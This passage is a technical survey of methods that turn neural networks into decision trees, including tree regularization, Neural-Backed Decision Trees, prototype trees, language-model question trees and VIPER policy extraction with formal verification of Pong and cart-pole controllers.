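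### The cost moves to the teacher

Tree regularization makes copying easier by making the network simpler. The TIMIT results show what this costs:

| Model | λ | Average path length | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU without penalty | 0 | 69.0 | 0.962 |
| GRU with tree penalty | 10 | 46.7 | 0.929 |
| GRU with tree penalty | 500 | 28.4 | 0.900 |
| GRU with tree penalty | 800 | 22.7 | 0.747 |
| GRU with tree penalty | 6,000 | 11.1 | 0.544 |
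| Directly trained tree | – | 59.2 | 0.867 |

At λ = 500, the network kept about a third of its lead over the directly trained tree, and the paths were less than half as long. But 28 tests are still too many for a person to follow. Wu and colleagues suggest that an average of up to 10 may be manageable and that trees above 20 are extremely hard, if not impossible, to understand. When the penalty brought the average down to 11, the network was barely better than guessing.

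A mild penalty can shorten the tree's decision paths without reducing accuracy. On the sepsis data, it cut the combined path length for the five outcomes from 94 to 61, while the AUC for predicting ventilation went from 0.878 to 0.881. At the penalty strength used for the seven-test ventilation tree, the AUC was 0.834, lower than the 0.851 of a directly trained tree, though that tree was much larger.

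Whether it is worth lowering the network's accuracy to raise the tree's fidelity depends on which model people will use. Suppose that, on a two-class task, a penalty lowers a network's accuracy from 95% to 90% and raises a small tree's fidelity from 80% to 95%. The possible range of the tree's accuracy then rises from 75–85% to 85–95%. This benefits someone who will use the tree, but someone who will use the network and wants the tree only as an explanation loses five points of accuracy in exchange for a more faithful one.

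This trade-off can still be worthwhile if people need to check decisions by hand. A hospital could run both the network and the tree and send the cases where they disagree to a doctor. Wu and colleagues recommend extra caution with such cases. They do not aim for perfect fidelity, because the network should be free to handle difficult cases that a small tree gets wrong, which it could not do if the two always agreed.

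Tree regularization cannot be used to audit a deployed network, because it produces a different network. TREPAN and Trustee can query the original network.

Complexity can also move to a part of the model that the penalty does not cover. Wu and colleagues combined a GRU with a hidden Markov model, which assigns each moment of a sequence to one of a fixed number of states. On TIMIT, this hybrid reached an AUC of 0.929 with an average path length of 10, far better than the GRU alone. But the tree explains only the GRU's corrections, so the reader must also understand a Markov model with 50 states. Even when the GRU's path length was zero, the hybrid's AUC was 0.913.

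### One small tree for each region

A single tree may have to be large because different rules apply to different groups. Regional tree regularization, from the 2019 paper, trains the network so that a separate small tree can copy it in each region of the input space. Doctors chose the regions for the medical tasks, for example by severity of illness or type of intensive-care unit.

Minimizing the sum of the path lengths of all the regions works badly, because cutting a simple region from 2 tests to 0 lowers the sum as much as cutting a complicated one from 8 to 6. Training can therefore reduce the simple region to a constant prediction. In a hospital, every patient in one group could then get the same prediction.

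Wu and colleagues therefore penalise only the region with the longest average path. This protects the simple regions, but training took about nine times as long, probably because two regions alternated as the most complicated. To solve this, they use sparsemax, a function that divides the penalty among the few most complicated regions and ignores the rest. For path lengths of 3.0, 2.6 and 1.0, its weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give the simplest region a weight of about 0.07, and in their experiments it also made some regions far too simple.

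They tested these penalties on a toy problem with five regions, 250 noisy training points and 5,000 test points:

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all regions | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Sum over regions | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Longest region only | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| Sparsemax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

Here a simpler network was also more accurate. The true rule was made of rectangles and the training labels were noisy, so the penalty mainly removed overfitting. Tree regularization works best under these conditions.

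On four standard data sets and the two medical ones, the regional trees had fidelities of 88% to 91%. At short path lengths, regional penalties also gave better predictions than a single-tree penalty. With very strong penalties, the networks performed about as well as trees trained directly in each region, as expected if they had become little more than trees.

Wu and colleagues stress that the regions must be meaningful to readers, who otherwise won't know which tree applies. But the study used an automatic clustering algorithm to define the regions for the four standard data sets, so those results support the optimisation method more than the readability of its explanations.

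### Other penalties and recent work

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, avoid the estimator by penalising the weights directly:

λ₁ Σ_l ‖W_l‖₁ + λ₂ Σ_l ‖W_lᵀW_l − I‖₁.

The first term pushes most weights in each layer towards zero. A unit in the first layer with only one non-zero weight responds to a single feature, like an axis-aligned split. The second term pushes the units' weight vectors towards right angles, so that the units do not all respond to the same features. Schaaf and colleagues report smaller trees and higher fidelity than with other penalties. The link to trees is less direct in deeper layers, because a single non-zero weight there selects a hidden unit that may combine many features.

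Another approach fixes the kind of tree in advance and penalises the network for differing from it. *Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (2019) trains an unrestricted predictor together with a simpler "witness", such as a decision tree, using a measure of how far their outputs differ. Neural-Backed Decision Trees likewise add a loss term that trains the network to fit a tree chosen beforehand.

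*Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data* (2026) trains networks on data from 812 cancer patients, using an adjustable interpretability penalty that is not based on trees. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) applies a penalty to soft trees that is meant to concentrate each test's weight on fewer features. If it does, hardening the trees into single-feature tests should degrade them less.

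*TreePIN²* (2026) reverses the order and builds a network from a tree already fitted to the data, much as Bouyahia and Kalogeratos did for their local explanations. Further training can then change all the connections, so the original tree describes the network's starting point, and its fidelity to the finished network has to be measured again.

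## Neural-Backed Decision Trees: replacing a network's last layer

Tree regularization makes a network easier for a tree to approximate, but the two models still sometimes disagree. A Neural-Backed Decision Tree (NBDT) avoids this by replacing an image classifier's last layer with a tree. *Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) presents the design as a way to make the decision process readable without losing accuracy.

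Replacing a network's last layer with a decision tree hardly changed accuracy on four standard data sets. But the tree performs only the last step of the computation, from the backbone's output to a class, and user studies give mixed evidence on how much it helps people.

### Building a tree from the last layer's weights

The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers x, called features. The last layer has a weight vector w_k for each class k, and the logit of that class is w_k·x (plus a constant, left out here). The network chooses the class with the highest logit. Wan and colleagues point out that this layer already amounts to a trivial tree, with a root and one leaf per class. They make a deeper one by grouping the classes:

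1. Take the weight vectors from a trained network and scale each to length 1.
2. Treat every class as a group of its own and merge the two groups with the most similar vectors.
3. Repeat until all the classes are in one group.

This procedure is agglomerative clustering, and the tree of merges is called the induced hierarchy. Ten classes take nine merges, so the tree for CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has nine inner nodes, and the tree for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet has 999. The hierarchy depends only on which classes have similar weights, so nobody has to supply it.

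Each leaf keeps the weight vector of its class, and each inner node gets the average of the vectors of all the classes below it. At each inner node, the tree takes the dot product of x with each child's vector, and a softmax turns the two scores into branch probabilities. Because an inner node's vector is an average, its score is the average logit of its classes. A root that separates animals from vehicles therefore compares the average animal logit with the average vehicle logit.

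That comparison can change the network's prediction. Suppose a tree has two animals on one side and two vehicles on the other, and an image of a cat produces the logits below. The animal logits average 1 and the vehicle logits average 2, so the root favours vehicles.

| Class | Logit | Network's probability | Branch probability at the root | Branch probability at the next node | Path probability |
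|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Horse | −4 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Car | 3 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Truck | 1 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The network assigns "cat" a probability of 95%, but the tree predicts "car". The image looks nothing like a horse, so the horse logit is low and pulls down the average for all animals.

### Recovering from a wrong turn

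An NBDT computes the path probability of every leaf and chooses the leaf with the highest. An ordinary hard tree would instead commit to the more likely branch at the root. *A Survey of Neural Trees* describes this as zero tolerance of mistakes, because an input that takes a wrong branch cannot return to the right one.

The winning leaf can therefore lie beyond the less likely branch, as in Frosst and Hinton's soft tree. *NBDT*, the technical paper on the method, presents this as a strength. In its example, the root favours one branch by 0.55 to 0.45, but the two leaves on that side tie at 0.275, while a confident node on the other side gives one leaf 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.4275. A confident node lower in the tree can thus correct an error the root made with low confidence.

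In Frosst and Hinton's tree, the most probable leaf and the average over all leaves can predict different classes. An NBDT has exactly one leaf per class, so both always predict the same class.

### The tree supervision loss

Using path probabilities does not correct the error on the cat in the earlier example, and ordinary training does little to fix it. Training rewards a high logit for the correct class compared with the other classes, not a high average for the correct group. The network's loss on that image is already only −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, so training on it further would change the network very little.

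Wan and colleagues therefore add a second term, the tree supervision loss:

L = β × CE(network's class probabilities, true label) + ω × CE(path probabilities, true label),

where CE is the cross-entropy and β and ω set the weight of each term. For the cat, the second term is −ln 0.27, or about 1.3, more than twenty times the first. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so this term adds up a separate loss for each node on the correct path. Every such node learns to prefer the correct branch.

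The loss changes the backbone as well as the last layer, since the features have to make the group averages informative. According to *NBDT*, the loss slows learning if applied too early, when the class weights are still nearly random, so ω starts at zero and grows during training. Wan and colleagues retrained the whole network where they could reproduce its original accuracy and otherwise fine-tuned the existing network.

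### Whose accuracy it is

The first three comparisons below use WideResNet28x10, a large convolutional network. The ImageNet comparison uses a version of EfficientNet, a smaller and more efficient one. The last column gives the lowest and highest share of test images on which the NBDT and the original network could agree, given their accuracies.

| Data set | Classes | Original network | NBDT | Possible agreement |
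|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 97.62% | 97.55% | 95.2–99.9% |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 82.09% | 82.97% | 65.1–99.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 67.65% | 67.72% | 35.4–99.9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 77.23% | 76.60% | 53.8–99.4% |

These results are excellent for a replacement model, but they do not measure fidelity, because the NBDT's accuracy comes from a network retrained with a different loss. On TinyImageNet, the two accuracies differ by only 0.07 points, but models with these accuracies could still disagree on well over half of the images. Actual agreement is probably much higher, but the accuracies alone cannot show that.

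Placing the tree on a network trained without the tree loss comes closer to a test of fidelity. *NBDT* gives the results for ResNet18, a standard network with 18 layers:

| Data set | Original network | Tree without the tree loss | Tree with the tree loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 75.92% | 61.93% | 77.09% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.13% | 45.51% | 64.23% |

Another table in the paper gives the last figure as 63.77%. Without retraining, the tree loses 14 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR100 and almost 19 on TinyImageNet, so it must disagree with the original network on at least that share of the images. An auditor who wants to understand a network already in use must therefore choose between a tree that copies it poorly and a more accurate tree that requires retraining, which produces a different network.

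Retraining with the tree loss improved the network's accuracy by up to 2 points even when its last layer was used in the ordinary way, without the tree. Some of the NBDT's accuracy on CIFAR100 may therefore come from the additional training signal, which groups similar classes, rather than from making decisions in sequence.

### What the names of the nodes mean

Given a photograph of a cat, the NBDT demonstration outputs a chain of decisions from general to specific, each with its probability: animal (99.47%), chordate (99.20%), carnivore (99.42%) and cat (99.86%). Multiplying these gives "cat" a path probability of 98%.

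Wan and colleagues took the names of the intermediate nodes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, so the tree did not learn them. Each node gets the most specific term that covers all the classes below it, so a node above "cat" and "dog" becomes "mammal". They call these names hypotheses, and they found that the nodes also respond to context, shape and colour. WordNet has no good term for many such groupings. *NBDT*'s examples are pencils and wires, which are both cylindrical, and fish and boats, which both appear in water. Every node had a WordNet name for CIFAR10, but only some did for ImageNet.

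To check the node names, Wan and colleagues used pictures of objects the network had never seen. If a node separates animals from vehicles, it should send elephants to the animal side. The node sorted most images of new animals and vehicles correctly, and a network trained on CIFAR10 correctly classified zebras as animals and ungulates. On such tests, the NBDT was up to 16 points more accurate than the original network. The original network had to choose one of its known classes, and its answer counted as correct if that class belonged to the right group.

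So the names are not arbitrary, but the test doesn't distinguish a node that detects animals from one that detects fur or grass, because pictures of elephants and zebras usually contain one or the other. Pictures of cars in meadows and horses on motorways would separate these explanations better, as the altered packets did for the VPN detector.

Wan and colleagues also argue that interpretability improves with accuracy. The hierarchy from their WideResNet cleanly separates animals from vehicles, while the one from ResNet10, which is 4 points less accurate on CIFAR10, groups cats and frogs with aeroplanes. Two hierarchies are weak evidence for a general rule. A sensible grouping is easier to name but not necessarily more informative, and someone checking ResNet10 might learn more from the odd grouping.

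Even a correct name describes only what a node separates, not how. Each test is a weighted sum of hundreds of the backbone's opaque features, and its weights, unlike Frosst and Hinton's filters, cannot be printed as a picture. Wan and colleagues accept this limit. They claim that the high-level decisions are interpretable and leave the low-level ones to the neural network.

As in other soft trees, the path to the winning leaf also does not fully explain the prediction whenever a high probability at a lower node outweighs the root's higher probability for the other branch.

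### Spotting errors and following advice

Wan and colleagues answer such doubts mainly on practical grounds. They call a model interpretable if people can tell when it has made a sizable mistake, a definition taken from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). *NBDT* describes three surveys that compare the tree with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's prediction.

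In the first survey, respondents saw three images and had to pick the one the model had misclassified, without seeing its final predictions. They chose correctly in 237 of 600 responses when shown the tree's intermediate decisions and their probabilities, compared with 87 when shown saliency maps and class probabilities.

The tree did almost three times as well, but guessing would give about 200 correct answers, so its 39.5% is only modestly better than chance. The 14.5% for saliency maps is so far below chance that the maps must have steered people towards the wrong image, which explains much of the difference.

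Wan and colleagues explain the tree's misses by the survey's hiding of the last decision, between two leaves, where about 37% of the tree's errors occur. If the survey contained the same share of such errors and people could only guess at them, they caught about 43% of the remaining errors. That is better, but at that rate a doctor or loan officer would still overlook more than half.

The second survey used images so blurred that unaided respondents named the right class only 27% of the time. Other respondents also saw two suggestions, one from the NBDT with its path and one from the original network with a saliency map. The two suggestions always differed. Each was right on 30% of the images, and on the other 40% both were wrong. These respondents followed the NBDT in 52% of their answers and the network in 28%.

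Wan and colleagues read this as a gain in trust. It could equally be over-trust, since the tree was no more reliable than the network. The respondents did not follow the tree blindly, though. They were right 42.5% of the time, whereas they would have been right 30% of the time by always accepting the tree's answer and 60% by always choosing the better suggestion. Seeing two suggested answers may have helped them regardless of the explanations, and the survey had no group that saw the suggestions without explanations.

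A third survey used only images on which both models predicted the same class, and asked people which model's explanation they trusted more. Among the 374 who chose one, 65.9% preferred the tree's. On misclassified images, 73.5% did. If the tree's explanations helped people find mistakes, fewer people should have preferred them on these images, so this result supports the over-trust interpretation.

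Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who supplied the definition, also found that transparency does not always help people use a model. In experiments with 3,800 people, they compared transparent and opaque models that made identical predictions. Participants could predict the output of a transparent model with few features more accurately. But they were no better at following its predictions when doing so would have helped, and transparency made them worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

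### Forests and prototype trees

*Deep Neural Decision Forests* (2015) used a network's features in trees before NBDTs did, training a network together with a set of soft trees. The forest averages all the leaves of all its trees, so no single path explains a prediction. When Wan and colleagues trained a forest of this type on ResNet18, it almost matched the plain network on CIFAR10 but reached only 67.18% on CIFAR100 and 44.56% on TinyImageNet, 10 and 20 points behind the NBDT. They may not have tuned this competing method as carefully as their own.

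Prototype trees, or ProtoTrees, such as the bird classifier that lost almost no accuracy when hardened, are designed to make the individual tests readable. The backbone divides a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and computes a feature vector for each cell. Each node stores a vector of the same kind, called a prototype, and compares it with the most similar cell. The image takes the right-hand branch with probability e^(−d), where d is the distance between the two vectors, so a distance of 0.1 gives 0.90 and a distance of 1 gives 0.37. After training, each prototype is replaced by the nearest vector from a training image, so the matching piece of that image can be shown at the node. A path might then be "red chest, black wing, no black stripe near the eye", which identifies a scarlet tanager.

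According to *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, the bird tree has about 200 prototypes and is 82.2% accurate, and a similar tree for 196 car models is 86.6% accurate. On images of the same size, the best opaque models in the comparison reached 87.5% on birds and 93.8% on cars. Averaging five trees raised the scores to 87.2% and 91.5%, but a reader must then check up to 45 prototypes for one bird instead of at most nine.

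The displayed patches also need interpretation. Prototypes near the root are often unclear, since a single patch has to divide many species. Some prototypes show background, such as a green leaf where one tree separates grey catbirds from black terns. The terns in the training photographs are usually surrounded by sky or water, so the researchers present the leaf as a learned bias that the tree reveals. But *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) found that the method for locating the patches is imprecise and that more faithful methods remove much of the apparent reliance on background, so the tree may have used the bird beside the leaf instead.

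Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested prototype trees on people who were not bird experts. Participants believed 66.0% of the correct predictions they saw and 62.8% of the wrong ones. When they had to choose the right class from four, they succeeded 33.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Their ratings of how similar an image was to a prototype had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's. They answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so their difficulty was with the prototype tree's tests rather than with decision trees in general.

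The study may understate how much a ProtoTree can help a patient reader. The full tree had 511 decision nodes and overwhelmed people in a pilot, so Kim and colleagues asked participants to make only the last two decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people give unreliable answers when asked to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that the study did not follow the steps by which prototype models reach a decision. These objections weaken the result on similarity ratings, but they matter less for the finding that people believed wrong predictions nearly as often as correct ones. That finding agrees with the NBDT surveys.

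### Trees on top of vision transformers

Later hybrids replaced the convolutional backbone with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and represents each patch using information from all the others. ViT-NeT and ViTree both use a transformer called Swin-B.

| Model | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| One ProtoTree | 82.2% | 86.6% |
| Five ProtoTrees | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| Swin-B without a tree | 91.2% | 94.5% |
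| ViT-NeT | 91.6% | 95.0% |
| ViTree | 92.0% | 95.1% |

The transformer alone is more accurate than five ProtoTrees, so most of the progress in the table comes from better backbones. Adding the trees raises accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points, but it also adds trainable layers, which could account for a gain of that size.

ViT-NeT uses prototypes much as a ProtoTree does, but its leaves are more complicated. In the formulas in *ViT-NeT* (Kim, Ko and Nam, 2022), each leaf adds the output of a classifier that uses features of the whole image. The final answer is an average over all the leaves. Someone who follows the prototypes along one path doesn't see what the other leaves or the whole-image classifier contribute. That classifier could be enough to identify the bird without the tree.

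In *ViTree*, Lao, Liu and colleagues (2024) criticise soft trees and prototypes for these reasons. Each node of their tree selects one patch of the input image and uses it to refine the image's representation. The model shows a single path of these patches, which avoids the problem of matching an image to stored examples.

The tree, however, refines the representation along every branch of its six levels before a further layer scores the results at all the leaves and picks one. The patches on the chosen path show which regions contributed to the selected representation, but the path is not a sequence of decisions in the usual sense, because no test at the root sent the image that way. Lao and colleagues also combine the tree's prediction with the transformer's ordinary output in a proportion learned during training, so the path explains little of the answer if the transformer's share is large.

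### Asking a language model

In all these hybrids, a reader sees the results of tests on features that only the network can compute. The Agentic Classification Tree (ACT; Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025), designed for text, uses tests that a person could also carry out. Each node is a yes-or-no question in plain language, such as whether a patient is coughing blood, and a language model answers it for each input.

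ACT grows its tree from the root down like CART, but it cannot list every possible question and score them all. It searches as follows:

1. Start with a neutral question that asks whether the example belongs to the positive class, without saying what that class is.
2. Have the language model answer it for every training example at the node, and compute the Gini impurity of the two resulting groups.
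3. Show the language model examples on which the answer did and did not match the true label, and ask what distinguishes them.
4. Have it criticise and rewrite the question on the basis of this feedback and the impurity.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 20 times, and keep the question with the lowest impurity.

The language model supplies the questions and the answers, but the tree learns from true labels rather than copying the language model's classifications. Grari and colleagues ran ACT with four small language models on five two-class tasks. The table compares the more accurate of two ACT settings, averaged over the four models, with DSPy, which optimises a prompt for classifying each text directly. The last two columns show a CART tree and RuleFit, which learns a set of if-then rules. Both use word frequencies and no language model.

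| Task | ACT | DSPy | CART | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis from patients' descriptions | 72.8% | 65.1% | 78.8% | 80.2% |
| Spam | 99.0% | 97.2% | 92.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules | 93.4% | 90.4% | 92.8% | 96.8% |
| Bank customers who leave | 65.2% | 54.1% | 63.2% | 63.0% |
| Film reviews | 95.1% | 95.2% | 66.8% | 75.2% |

Structuring the language model's work as a tree improved accuracy by an average of 4.7 points over DSPy. The gains over the simpler methods vary by task: ACT is far ahead on film reviews, where irony and negation make single words unreliable, but loses on tuberculosis to an ordinary tree that counts words. ACT reached 82.3% on tuberculosis and beat both when it used GPT-4.1 Mini, the strongest of the four models. Its accuracy therefore depends on how well the model answers the questions.

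Trees of depth 4 used roughly three questions per patient, averaging about 80 characters each. Of the seven tuberculosis symptoms that ACT's questions covered, five also appear in established medical sources. "Severe pain" and shortness of breath do not, and the tree left out four symptoms that the sources list, including chest pain. A doctor can notice such gaps by reading the tree, but would find this very hard to do from an NBDT's weights.

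Grari and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may answer a question wrongly or inconsistently. The tree does not explain why the model answered "yes" for a particular patient, and the network that produces the answer is far larger than any backbone in the image hybrids. But anyone with the patient's description can answer the same question and dispute the result, which is not possible with a weighted sum of a backbone's features, even when the node has a name like "carnivore".

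## Decision trees distilled from reinforcement-learning policies

Most of the trees described so far classify inputs one at a time, so a mistake on one input doesn't affect the next. The cart-pole and heat-pump trees instead copied a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state of an environment. Reinforcement learning trains a network's policy by trial and error to maximize the total reward over an episode, such as one game. Copying such a policy is harder than copying a classifier because the tree's actions affect which states come next.

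Agreement with the teacher is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy tree performs. But a computer can often prove properties of a small policy tree's behaviour that would be infeasible to prove for the network, and this advantage can matter more than readability.

### Errors that lead to unfamiliar states

Suppose a tree learns to steer from recordings of a driver who always stays in the middle of the road. A small error takes the car towards the edge, where the recordings contain no examples, so further errors become more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a learner that errs with probability ε on the states its expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average in an episode of T steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that limit is 10 mistakes per episode,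 compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

The problem appeared in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, extra laps by a human expert did not improve the learned controller, because the laps were very similar and showed little about how to recover from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the learner had no example of what to do when it was right next to one, and it often got stuck there.

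Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and train a first learner on them.
2. Run the learner and record the states it reaches.
3. Label these states with the actions the expert would have taken, and add them to the data.
4. Train a new learner on all the data collected so far. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the learner that performs best.

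DAgger has the teacher label the states the learner visits, rather than the states the teacher visits. After 15 rounds of DAgger, a racing controller never fell off the track. Labelling the learner's states is tedious for a human expert but easy for a network, which can label any number of them.

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much reward can be lost through a single mistake. If ε is now the error rate on the learner's own states, the learner loses at most about uTε compared with the expert. Here u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. When one wrong action ends the game, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

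### VIPER: more weight on critical states

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that this made its trees much larger than necessary. Their algorithm, VIPER, also uses the teacher's estimates of future reward. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on, and V(s) is the expected total from following the teacher straight away. VIPER gives each state the weight

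V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

which is the amount that the worst possible action would cost there. It collects states in rounds, as DAgger does. In each round it draws a new training set from all the states so far, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight, and grows a CART tree on the result.

In a ball game, when the ball is far away, V might be 20 and even the worst action might leave an expected reward of 19.9, so the weight is 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, V might again be 20 but the worst action might leave only 10, so the weight is 10. If the data contain 1,000 states of the first kind and 10 of the second, a tree that matches the teacher on all of the first and none of the second agrees with it 99% of the time. After resampling, each kind makes up about half of the training set (1,000 × 0.1 = 10 × 10), so the same tree would match the teacher only about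 half the time on that set. CART therefore gains far more than before from splits that get the critical states right.

When a teacher provides action probabilities but no Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability in place of the action's Q-value. A state then gets a high weight if the network assigns a very low probability to at least one action, which is only indirect evidence that the action would reduce the return.

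### Higher agreement, lower reward

Bastani and colleagues use a simple example to show that the policy with higher agreement can earn less. An agent starts in the middle of a row of states and can move left or right. In a version with 30 time steps, the row extends nine states in each direction. From the eighth state on the left, the agent can step down to collect a reward of 30, but the ninth is a dead end. The ninth state on the right gives a slightly smaller reward, say 29.5. The teacher walks left and steps down at the right place. Two very simple policies compare with it as follows:

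| Policy | Agreement with the teacher on the states visited | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 of 10 | 29.5 |

The first policy makes a single mistake, walking past the place where it should step down, and loses the entire reward. The second disagrees with the teacher at nearly every step, but most of these steps don't reduce the reward still available, because the teacher could still have turned round and collected all of it.

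Bastani and colleagues prove that the expected sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over an episode, where a is the action the policy takes, equals the reward the policy loses compared with the teacher. Here that loss is 30 for "always left" and 0.5 for "always right".

VIPER's weights are cruder, because they use the reward lost by the worst action instead of by the action taken. In this example, trying to step down anywhere else on the row ends the episode with no reward, so every state where either policy disagrees with the teacher has a weight of 30. The weighted errors add up to 30 for "always left" and 270 for "always right", so the weighting still favours "always left", the worse policy.

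Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, similarly criticise VIPER for separating right actions from wrong ones without comparing the wrong ones with each other. Their method grows the tree using a separate cost for every action. They also point out that DAgger and VIPER add states that the teacher might never reach, and that these states affect the tree's structure. A tree that replaces the network needs those states because its own errors will lead it there, but a tree that explains a network still in use then uses splits on situations the network may never face.

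### Pong with 769 nodes

The main test of VIPER was the Atari game Pong, in which each side tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle and the best possible score is 21. The teacher was a network that played from images and always scored 21. The tree instead received seven numbers extracted from the images, describing the position and motion of the ball and paddle. This table gives the size of the smallest tree that reached each score:

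| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

VIPER's trees are 4 to 27 times smaller. Raising the score from 20 to the maximum of 21 takes six times as many nodes. A 769-node tree is too large to read as a whole, but Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly for verification.

The tree takes the same action in every state within a leaf's box, so a program can analyze whole regions instead of testing individual states. For example, it can find how far a state can change before the tree's action changes by computing the distance to the nearest box with a different action.

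Verifying the smaller tree took under 2.9 seconds for each of five random Pong states. Bastani and colleagues also applied Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying neural networks, to a network that used the same seven numbers as inputs. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Its answers were precise only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. DAgger's larger tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state, so a smaller tree is considerably faster to verify.

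### A losing position that testing missed

A policy can be robust to small changes and still play badly. Proving that a tree never loses also requires an exact description of how the game responds to each action. Bastani and colleagues did not have one for Atari Pong, so they wrote a simpler version in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that played this version perfectly in tests.

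If a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, it will keep returning and the tree will never lose, so a proof only has to cover 40 steps rather than an endless game. Bastani and colleagues used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to look for a starting position where this claim fails. It found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it.

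They fixed this in two ways, either by adding a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the region where the tree had acted badly, or by making the paddle slightly longer. After each fix, they ran the verification again and proved that no losing position remained. Every check took less than five seconds. The first repair would be much harder in a network, where changing the weights to correct one case can alter the behaviour in many others.

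These proofs apply to the tree, not to the network it was distilled from. The network did not lose from the position where the tree lost, but Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot know whether it loses from others. The proofs therefore help only if the tree plays the game in place of the network.

A proof covers only the specified property and model of the environment. For cart-pole, a tree with three nodes (one test and two actions) earned the maximum reward of 200. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten time steps and for a linear approximation of the physics. On a version of the task where the cart should stay in place, neither the tree nor the network made the system settle at its target, as stability requires. The reward only required the pole not to fall. To get a stable controller, Bastani and colleagues had to extract a new tree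 from a conventional control algorithm instead of the network. They then proved stability for a small region around the target, using a more accurate approximation of the physics.

On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree that earned a reward of 4,014, or 96% of its teacher's 4,189. But the tree had 9,757 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues reported no proofs about its behavior.

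### A power-grid tree that outlasts its teacher

In toy Pong and cart-pole, the teacher network was already perfect, so the tree could at best equal it. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a tree from an imperfect teacher, and the tree outperformed it.

The task is to keep a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines running by changing how its parts are connected, using 219 possible actions. If lines stay overloaded, they can disconnect and cause a blackout. Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded the network's choices only in states where at least one line was above 85% of its limit, so that calm periods would not dominate the data. They trained a tree with at most 100 leaves and, for comparison, a random forest of 100 trees. Agreement in the table is the share of test states in which each model chose the network's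 most probable action. The other columns come from 100 new episodes of up to three weeks.

| Controller | Agreement | Mean reward | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 1,821 | 3 |
| Network | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Tree (199 nodes) | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Random forest (190,628 nodes) | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

The forest agreed with the network 15 percentage points less often than the tree did, but the forest and the tree performed almost identically, and both did better than the network.

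Dmitruka and Freivalds offer several explanations for the tree's gain over the network. The network was not fully trained, and it chose its actions partly at random, so it sometimes took a poor one. The tree always takes its top-ranked action, and it was trained only on states where the choice of action matters. Having the network always take its most probable action would show how much of the gain comes from removing the randomness.

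The tree's 78.3% agreement with the network is also less impressive than it looks, because one leaf covers 89.6% of the training samples and always reconfigures the same substation in the same way. If the test states were similar, the tree would choose a different action in at most 10.4% of them, so a controller that always chose this action would agree with the network at least 67.9% of the time. Much of the tree's success may therefore depend on a few good configurations, and a controller limited to the two or three most common actions would be a useful baseline.

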